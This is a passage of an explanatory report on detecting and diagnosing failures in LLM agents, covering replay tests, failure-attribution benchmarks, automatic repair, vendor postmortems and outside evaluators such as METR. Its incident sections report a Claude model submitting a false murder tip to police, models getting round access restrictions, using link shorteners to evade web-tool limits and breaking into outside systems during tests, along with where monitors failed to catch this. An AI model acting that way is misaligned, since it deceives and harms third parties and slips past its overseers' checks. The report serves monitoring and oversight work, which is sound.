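| Search of the treaty database | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 1 ÷ √(10 × 1) = 0.32 |

The date filter stands out. The opening model call appears in every failing run but gets a low score because it also appears in every healthy run. The model could still be at fault. If the provider had made it slightly worse for everyone, the formula couldn't show that, and the administrator would need runs from before the change.

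A high score can also mislead. If accountants used the date filter mainly for hard questions, it would get a high score even if it worked perfectly. Comparing only questions of similar difficulty reduces this problem, and turning off the filter shows whether it is the cause.

Famas is a spectrum-analysis method for systems of several agents. It runs the same task repeatedly, which is expensive, and requires the correct answer to the task, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Repeated runs and correct answers are easier to get in testing than in production. An operator can use ordinary runs instead, as in the example, if people have checked which ones failed.

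### Replay and single-change tests

Replay means running an agent again from a recorded point. In one version, the replay software answers each tool call with the recorded result instead of calling the tool. This avoids repeating actions such as issuing a refund, and it means any variation between replays comes from the model.

In the earlier rental trace, the agent searched the ledger for "repairs", received an empty list, and invented a cost of $4,280. Suppose the administrator replays the final model call 20 times with its recorded input, and the model invents a cost in 12 of them. The administrator then tries two changes separately:

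- Replacing the empty list with the client's real maintenance costs reduces the failures from 12 to none.
- Keeping the empty list, but adding an instruction to report any search that finds nothing, reduces them from 12 to one.

Each change prevents the failure, so the failure has two causes: the agent searched for the wrong word, and the model fills gaps. The developer should fix both, because correcting the search term repairs only this answer. Another search will eventually return nothing, and the model could fill that gap too.

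Rare failures need more replays. If the original run fails in only one replay in ten, 20 replays have a 12% chance of all succeeding even after a change that fixes nothing.

Recorded results are useful only while the agent repeats the calls in the log. With the new instruction, it might search for "maintenance" instead, and the log has no result for that search. The administrator then needs a working tool connected to a copy of the ledger. A working tool is also the only way to reproduce a fault in the tool itself.

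In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the recorded commands of coding agents in fresh containers. They compared each result with the original, ignoring differences in values such as timestamps, and reproduced 70 of 94 runs exactly. Runs that involve live websites or a changing database would probably be harder to reproduce.

### Failure attribution

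Reading a long trace takes a person a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means identifying the component and the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the usual target, the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated the systems behind 126 of the runs, and the other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, which its developers designed by hand. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. The work took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run.

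The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. The models read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in two and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. In 2025 the best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

By late 2026 the results had improved a great deal, though much less for long runs.

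| Benchmark | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best result in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the output of which earlier steps. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and a wrong count appeared at step 19. The map connected the three steps, and comparing the ranking with the second agent's reading of it showed that the error began at step 16.

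The tracing accounts for much of the gain. Removing the links that show how errors spread lowered step accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. The same model found only 17.9% of the steps when it read the whole log at once, so a newer model wasn't enough by itself. Liao and colleagues also trace how errors spread. With the much older GPT-4o, they found 50.0% of the steps in the generated systems and 32.8% in Magentic-One.

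DeFA's 80.3% on Who&When Pro is weaker evidence of how well it handles real failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the label for the faulty step reliable, but the runs average only 7.5 steps, and simply reading the whole log was enough to find 69.7% of the faulty steps.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of a busy agent. It contains 1,140 natural failures, averaging 156 steps each. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. The paper's method, RCTA, found the step where that error occurred in 24.1% of the runs, and the best competing method found it in 13.2%. DeFA also did poorly on long runs, finding only 17.2% of the decisive steps in the longest Who&When runs.

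Attribution can still help without naming the exact step. DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, which gives an administrator a reasonable place to start reading. A system that improves an agent's written instructions also did 6 to 15 percentage points better on new spreadsheet tasks when it received DeFA's diagnoses as feedback. DeFA needs about nine model calls per run, which is a modest obstacle. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) generates no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

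### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

One agent usually acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a failure attribution method can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a 50-step run with five equally active agents, a random guess has a 20% chance of naming the right agent and a 2% chance of naming the right step.

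Some agents are also more likely to be at fault than others. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the role that was most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time. RCTA is right 51.1% of the time, only about 11 points better.

People disagree about the step as well. When two LongRCA annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, the chosen steps were over 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but scores on such a benchmark are low partly because the question is hard.

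### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

A visible error often results from a mistake many steps earlier, so a reviewer who starts with the error message may look in the wrong place.

An agent's first departure from the right path can also come before the decisive step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates the two in its study of 95 failed runs. In 40 of them, the first departure was a decision. If the agent could still have recovered at a later step, the developer can intervene in two places.

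The labels in Who&When are expert judgements that nobody tested by correcting the chosen step and rerunning the agent. Shen and colleagues restarted a failed run from many of its steps and measured how often it succeeded from each. If five of eight restarts from step 10 succeed but none from step 15 do, the agent went wrong somewhere between those steps, and further restarts can narrow the range.

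This took an average of 331 restarts per failed run. The researchers then compared the results with the first mistakes that four OpenAI models had identified in 47 runs. For 66% of those labels, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the labelled step. The models identified the step where it fell most in only seven of 188 answers. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

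Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model labeled gave no improvement. Some failures had no single point to find, because the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

The labels can still be useful. The measurements compare each action with what the same agent usually does, so a mistake it makes nearly every time causes little or no drop, even though it may be the most important one for the developer to fix. In 28 of the 150 coding tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts, and restarting it at any step would be unlikely to help. Such tasks may need a better model or different tools.

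Restarting a run hundreds of times takes too many resources for routine use, but an operator can do it for a serious incident. For ordinary failures, the operator can treat a label from an automatic method as a hypothesis and test it with a few replays.

### LumiMAS

LumiMAS, the monitoring system by Solomon and colleagues, detects abnormal runs and then diagnoses them. A small neural network learns what timing, token use and text are normal for a group of agents from over 2,000 healthy runs, and flags runs that differ. A classification agent then assigns each flagged run a fault type or marks it as harmless. A root-cause agent uses that classification to find the first agent that behaved abnormally and explain how the fault spread.

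The researchers tested the detector on hallucination, bias and three kinds of attack, with equal numbers of healthy and faulty runs. On average it was right 75% of the time, caught 77% of the faults and raised false alarms on 27% of healthy runs. It took 0.057 seconds per decision and used no tokens. The fastest approach based on a language model took 8.4 seconds on average.

The averages combine very different results. The detector was right about 94% of the time when a malicious web page misled the agents, but only 48% of the time when someone had planted false information in their database.

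The classification agent cut false alarms by about 60%, which would lower the average rate to roughly 11%. At 10,000 runs a day, that could still mean more than 1,000 false alarms daily. The root-cause agent was better than the language-model judges at tracing attacks but slightly worse at tracing hallucination and bias.

The classifier also tended to mistake attacks for hallucinations. This is a serious weakness because the root-cause agent relies on the classification. An administrator who believes the diagnosis might rewrite the prompt and leave the planted text in the database.

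### AI investigators in operations

Some companies now have an AI agent with access to logs, code changes and past incidents investigate alerts first. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one used by the team behind Amazon's coding tool Kiro. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling halfway, and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

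It first gathered the background, then measured the problem, classified it and ruled out competing explanations. Each claim in its report linked to the query behind it. The diagnosis narrowed the cause to a bug or a problem with scaling capacity and recommended next steps. The engineer on call read the report and decided whether to escalate the problem or fix the bug.

In another incident, the agent matched each error to the server group that had handled the request. Two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors, and the rest had none. The problem involved uneven limits on different groups, though it had first looked like a capacity shortage for the whole model. The investigation also exposed a bug in another service. The agent was comparing failing and healthy runs, as in the fourth stage, but on a scale that a tired engineer would be unlikely to attempt at night.

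The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and about 97% of its tool calls only read data. Engineers write the rules it follows and review the instructions it drafts for future incidents. In ambiguous cases, it queries models from three providers and looks for more evidence if their answers differ.

The company is describing a product it sells, and it doesn't say how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong. The example also involves a fault in an online service, where errors and delays show up clearly in the logs, while an agent that gives slightly worse tax advice leaves much weaker evidence.

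Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* has the same limits. The monitoring company reports that its AI assistant found the cause of a database failure in eight minutes, while the engineer on call took 28. The cause was an AI-generated database query that had passed its tests and a human review. Most of the time went into establishing whether the company's own update had caused the failure, so it makes sense to check the list of recent changes early in the order of work.

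An operator can test an AI investigator on past incidents with known causes, mixed with periods when nothing was wrong. The periods without faults matter because a model asked to find a fault will often report one even when none exists, as Shen and colleagues saw with successful runs.

### Repairing a failed run

Dubey tested whether an agent could correct itself after one of the deterministic checks had flagged its answer. The system took the run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue from there. Dubey compared several kinds of help on the same 55 wrong answers:

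| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing but another try | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| Details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The methods should be compared with another try, because a model that varies from run to run will sometimes succeed the second time without any help. Naming the failed check was the only method that did clearly better than another try after allowing for the number of methods tested. The gap between 45% and 36% is about five runs, so it may be chance. Still, details didn't help more, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total.

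Across all 120 runs, naming the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and turned no correct answers into wrong ones. It took about one extra model call per run. The result depends on the checks, which raised no false alarms in this test. A monitor that flagged many correct answers would send them back for repair, and some might come out wrong.

Repair worked badly when the agent wasn't at fault. In a separate test of 25 runs with planted faults, another try fixed four of the five cases of goal drift but no other kind of fault. When a tool was broken, the agent called it again and got the same broken result.

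AgentTether, as Dubey describes it, waits until a run has failed, compares the run with a model of normal behaviour to find the part that went wrong, and turns the finding into guidance for a new attempt. It repaired 59% of failed tasks in a simulated banking service, but this figure isn't comparable with Dubey's 45% because the agents, tasks and failures were different. Dubey's method can correct an answer before the user receives it. AgentTether can use evidence from the complete run, but the failed attempt may already have moved money or changed a record, and someone must undo that before the agent tries again.

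### When automatic repair hides a fault

An agent can be repaired without anyone learning why it failed. This is acceptable for an occasional arithmetic mistake but dangerous when the same fault keeps returning.

Suppose a search tool fails in 5% of runs and automatic repair fixes 90% of those failures. Users see a failure rate of 0.5%. If the tool gets worse and fails in 20% of runs, users still see only 2%, and a monitor that scores final answers may be slow to react. Meanwhile, the operator pays for four times as many repairs. If the tool then stops working, automatic repair has no alternative to use.

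The operator should record the result of the first attempt separately from the final result, and apply the CUSUM test to the share of runs that need repair. The operator should also keep the trace of the failed attempt, since the repaired trace may contain no sign of the fault. When the same check fails repeatedly with the same tool or prompt version, the system should open a ticket even if every repair succeeds.

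A repaired answer also needs a different test from the one that flagged the original. An agent that retries until its totals add up may still have the wrong answer. To catch such errors, Dubey graded the repaired answers against correct ones that the agent never saw. In production, people can review a random sample of repairs instead.

Some faults should go straight to a person. If a tool returns data in a form it should never produce, Dubey's system escalates the run without attempting a repair. Forbidden actions and suspected attacks should also go straight to a person, because a second attempt could repeat the harm or overwrite evidence of how it happened.

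## Incidents traced from first sign to fix

After an incident, companies sometimes publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and how they found out. If it gives enough dates, readers can work out when the fault began, what the first sign was, who noticed it, when diagnosis began, when someone found the cause and when the fix went out.

Published postmortems are a selected sample. A company can't describe a fault nobody has noticed, and it has little reason to write at length about one it repaired within an hour. It is more likely to publish when many customers have complained. The delays in these cases are therefore a poor guide to the typical delay, although they show how detection can fail. Most of these accounts are also Anthropic's descriptions of its own mistakes.

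### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of the coding agent Claude Code complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents, but not agents that called Anthropic's models directly through the API.

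| Change | Fault begins | First sign and who noticed | Diagnosis begins | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Users said the agent seemed less intelligent | Early March | Known from the start | 7 April, after 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | During the same investigation | After more than a week of work | 10 April, after 15 days |
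| Word limits in the prompt | 16 April | Anthropic saw a lower test score | During the same investigation | By 20 April | 20 April, after 4 days |

The first change resembles the lowered default in the earlier tax example, except that Anthropic announced it with a message in the product. Long reasoning had sometimes made the screen appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable than high effort but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. When users complained, it made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default.

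Anthropic could not have learned much about the cause from any monitor, because it had already measured the loss before the release. It had misjudged how much users would mind. The small number of users who changed the setting was misleading, since people often keep a default that doesn't suit them. A better trigger would have been a comparison between two randomly chosen groups of users, one on each setting. A week of unusually hard work would affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't cause a false alarm.

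### The bug that discarded reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the conversation so far with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps recently used conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a period without activity, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the model has to process all of it again on the next request.

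Engineers wanted to reduce the cost of resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour. They planned to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a payment program. The agent works out that it must not rename a certain field, because another program reads it, and edits two files accordingly. After the developer takes a lunch break, the agent can still see the two edits but not its reason for leaving the field alone. It may work the reason out again and lose it again a few turns later. If the developer sends a message while the agent is using a tool, the agent loses even its reasoning from the current piece of work.

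The bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran from start to finish without a break would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those engineers used to test the public version. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

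The bug left a clear trace in the cost data. Each time Claude Code removed reasoning, the request no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to reprocess it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A healthy session should miss the cache once after a long break and then hit it again. A monitor that checked for three misses in a row within a few minutes could probably have raised an alert on the first day without judging any answers. It would still have raised some false alarms, for example when the cache dropped conversations early during a busy hour.

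### Testing the prompt one line at a time

Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and repeated a broader set of tests to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately reverted the prompt.

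With many tests, one low score could be chance, but a drop in two models is less likely to be. Reverting the prompt was also a small step to take in response to a possible false alarm. The method takes more work as a routine check, because a 40-line prompt needs 41 rounds of testing. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about two harmless lines will look harmful. The method can also miss two lines that do the same damage, because removing either one leaves the other in place. This matters here because Anthropic found that the word limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

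### How overlapping changes looked like random variation

Each change affected different users at different times. The table shows what three hypothetical users would have experienced.

| Period | Default effort, short sessions | High effort, long breaks | High effort, short sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Worse | Normal | Normal |
| 26 March–6 April | Worse | Worse | Normal |
| 7–9 April | Normal | Worse | Normal |
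| 10–15 April | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 16–19 April | Worse | Worse | Worse |

On 8 April the first user would have reported an improvement, the second would still have been complaining, and the third would not have noticed a problem. Together, their reports would have shown scattered dissatisfaction with no common date or symptom. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

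Separate totals for each effort setting, and for sessions with and without a long break, would have made the pattern much easier to see but would also have caused more false alarms.

A user's analysis pointed to another possible trigger. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

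An operator could count how many files an agent reads before its first edit, using ordinary tool-call spans and no judge. At Anthropic's scale, random variation would cause few false alarms. Harmless changes, such as a new model that needs to read less or a wave of users with simpler projects, would cause more. Someone would have to check each alert against recent releases.

One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream". Another user reported that the word limits were still in the prompt after the announced repair. Although this is a single report, it gives operators a good reason to rerun their own failed tasks before they accept that a provider has fixed a fault.

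### The three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic had similar problems seven months earlier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that served its models.

| Fault | Fault begins | First sign and who noticed | Diagnosis begins | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Users complained in early August | Late August | By 4 September | 4 September, after 30 days |
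| Corrupted output | 25 August | Users complained more often in late August | Late August | By 2 September | 2 September, after 8 days |
| Faulty choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Anthropic saw it in Haiku 3.5, and users later reported problems with Opus 3 | Late August | By 12 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. After one request reached a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect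 them with the traffic change.

An average quality score would have been nearly useless for detecting the early fault. Suppose 8% of normal requests fail and 38% of misrouted ones do. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 8.24%, and the fixed test described earlier would need about 80,000 scored requests to detect the change. With 16% misrouted, it would need about 230. If the provider tested requests on the long-conversation servers separately, it would need only about ten. It could also alert whenever a short request reached one of those servers, without scoring the answer and with hardly any false alarms. Only the provider can run these checks, because customers can't see which server handled their request.

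Some of the corrupted output was easy to recognise, such as Thai characters in the middle of a response to an English question. A rule that compares the alphabets of the question and the answer could have caught these cases within hours, though it would also flag translation requests. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third bug came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A temporary fix from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed that fix because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, and the bug surfaced. Comparing the shortcut with an exact calculation on a small sample of requests would have exposed the difference with a modest amount of extra computing.

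Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. On 9 September, 35 days after the first bug began, Anthropic gave dates for two of the faults in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, and thanked users for detailed reports. An administrator with a failing agent could then check whether its bad runs fell within those dates.

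### Whether the promises of 2025 would have caught the faults of 2026

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

More sensitive evaluations could have caught the word limits, since a broader set of tests did reveal the drop. Anthropic had tested that prompt for weeks before release, but with too narrow a set of tests. The promise would have helped only if the company had applied it to prompt changes as well as server changes.

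Continuous tests on production systems would probably have missed the discarded reasoning. The API worked normally throughout, and even a test run through Claude Code would have had to pause for over an hour and then resume to catch the bug. Better tools for investigating user reports might have shortened the search for it. Anthropic already had a test result that gave some indication of the problem with the lower default.

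Anthropic's promises of April 2026 fit the newer faults more closely. More employees will use the public version of Claude Code, and Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. These measures would have given Anthropic a good chance of catching the problem with the word limits. The fault that discarded reasoning could still go unnoticed in a gradual release if nobody looked separately at sessions with long breaks.

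### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The Claude Code faults took many runs to recognise. One run in July 2026 was abnormal enough to justify an alarm by itself, but it went unnoticed for more than two months.

Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model sent a message through the site's tip form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

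Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the message in the site's records, labelled as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. So the only automatic filter known to have reacted at the time was on the receiving side, and it did not alert Anthropic. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

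Anthropic made the case public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. The report also covers runs in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It notified the government agencies involved and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

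"Persistence" is a poor label for the false tip, because no restriction blocked it. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A monitor with the same list of rules might well have passed the run.

A rule that blocked every form on a live website would have stopped the tip before it was sent, but it would also have blocked search boxes, newsletter sign-ups and many other harmless forms. If 2,000 of 10,000 such runs used a form and one of them did something serious, only one alert in 2,000 would matter. That would be too many false alarms for an agent that serves customers. But in an evaluation, nobody is waiting for the result, and a false stop wastes only a little computing. Anthropic could have allowed ordinary searches, blocked all other forms automatically,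 and had a person read a sample of the blocked forms the next day.

By the end of August, Anthropic had a monitor that acts at this speed. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip even if it had been running in July, because the task required internet access and the model had nothing to escape from.

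### A search through 481 million transcripts

The classifier was a response to more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agent that did the search overlooked a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access.

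Staff found that set, which the company's own search had missed, in August while collecting transcripts that METR, the outside evaluator, had requested. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that contained simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is one serious incident for about every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. At ten minutes each, people would have needed more than 750 years of full-time labour to review all 9.2 million.

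An alarm on network traffic would have been much faster and used far fewer resources. These tests were supposed to have no internet access, so any successful connection to an outside address proved that something was wrong. Ordinary programs may try to fetch updates in the background, but those attempts fail in a properly sealed environment. An alert triggered only by successful connections would have had almost no false alarms, and it could have gone off before the model broke into anything.

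### Testing at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that runs other organisations' models to test them, so it is an operator but not an AI company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

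The institute published its own report on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's later account includes no date for the first sign or the start of the diagnosis, so the detection delay is unknown.

About one run in five had the fault, so reading a few transcripts would have been an effective trigger. Someone who read five of the 43 at random would have had a 71% chance of seeing at least one of the nine faulty runs, and reading ten would have raised that to 93%. This takes a few hours of expert time and causes few false alarms, provided the reader knows where the test was supposed to end. The same method would have had little chance of catching the Philadelphia tip if that was one bad run among thousands.

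The network alarm that suited Anthropic's sealed tests would have failed here because every permitted website visit would have set it off. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. When access is off, any successful outside connection is again a reliable reason to stop the run.

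## How outside evaluators and regulators monitor agents

Outsiders seldom see an agent's runs as they happen. They rely on their own tests, company reports, news stories, and records obtained after something has gone wrong. They can sometimes notice a fault they cannot explain. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

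| Outsider | What it sees | How often | Can it demand a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator invited by a developer | Internal documents, unreleased models and some logs, on terms the developer accepts | Usually for a few weeks at a time | No, but it can publish its doubts if the terms allow |
| Independent tester of a public product | The answers and visible steps in its own test runs | As often as it can afford | No |
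| Incident database | News stories and reports from the public | Whenever someone reports an event | No |
| Regulator | Reports that the law requires, and records it requests | After an incident, or during an inquiry | Yes, within its legal powers |

### Evaluators invited by a developer

An invited evaluator can see far more than other outsiders, but usually for a short time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, over one month. Rein and Kaufman's later *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in what the company's monitoring covered.

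METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. The second report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment.

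Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

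This is much less reassuring than the rating suggests. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. The review covered the models as of 15 July and appeared 97 days later.

METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers of the public version this, but those readers had no way to check how much the missing examples mattered.

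Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict on a different section of Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said that with only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

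### Deeper access and more redactions

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require redactions.

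METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

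METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published everything it wrote in the October review, but it had seen relatively little. In November it saw much more and had to leave out most of the best evidence. The November arrangement probably produces better judgements, since METR can question what the company tells it, but it also requires the public to take more on trust.

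Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Financial auditors with such ties would usually have to withdraw from the audit.

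The October review is some evidence against the charge of bias, because METR published harsh criticism while Anthropic still held a veto. It doesn't address the point about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR relies on an agreement with the company. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, but a company could still withdraw access when it became inconvenient.

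Outside evaluators can push a company to investigate by publishing their findings. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on its cyber tests, and 80 days later, on 23 October, Anthropic published its own investigation of those tests.

### Testers who use public products

Anyone with an account can give a commercial agent the same tasks every night and publish the results. The tester needs no permission and sees the product that customers use, including its default settings. The main limit is the number of tasks.

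A tester that runs 50 coding tasks a night on an agent that normally passes 60% of them could detect the following drops in the pass rate. The figures assume a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 20% chance of missing the drop, and a precisely known normal pass rate.

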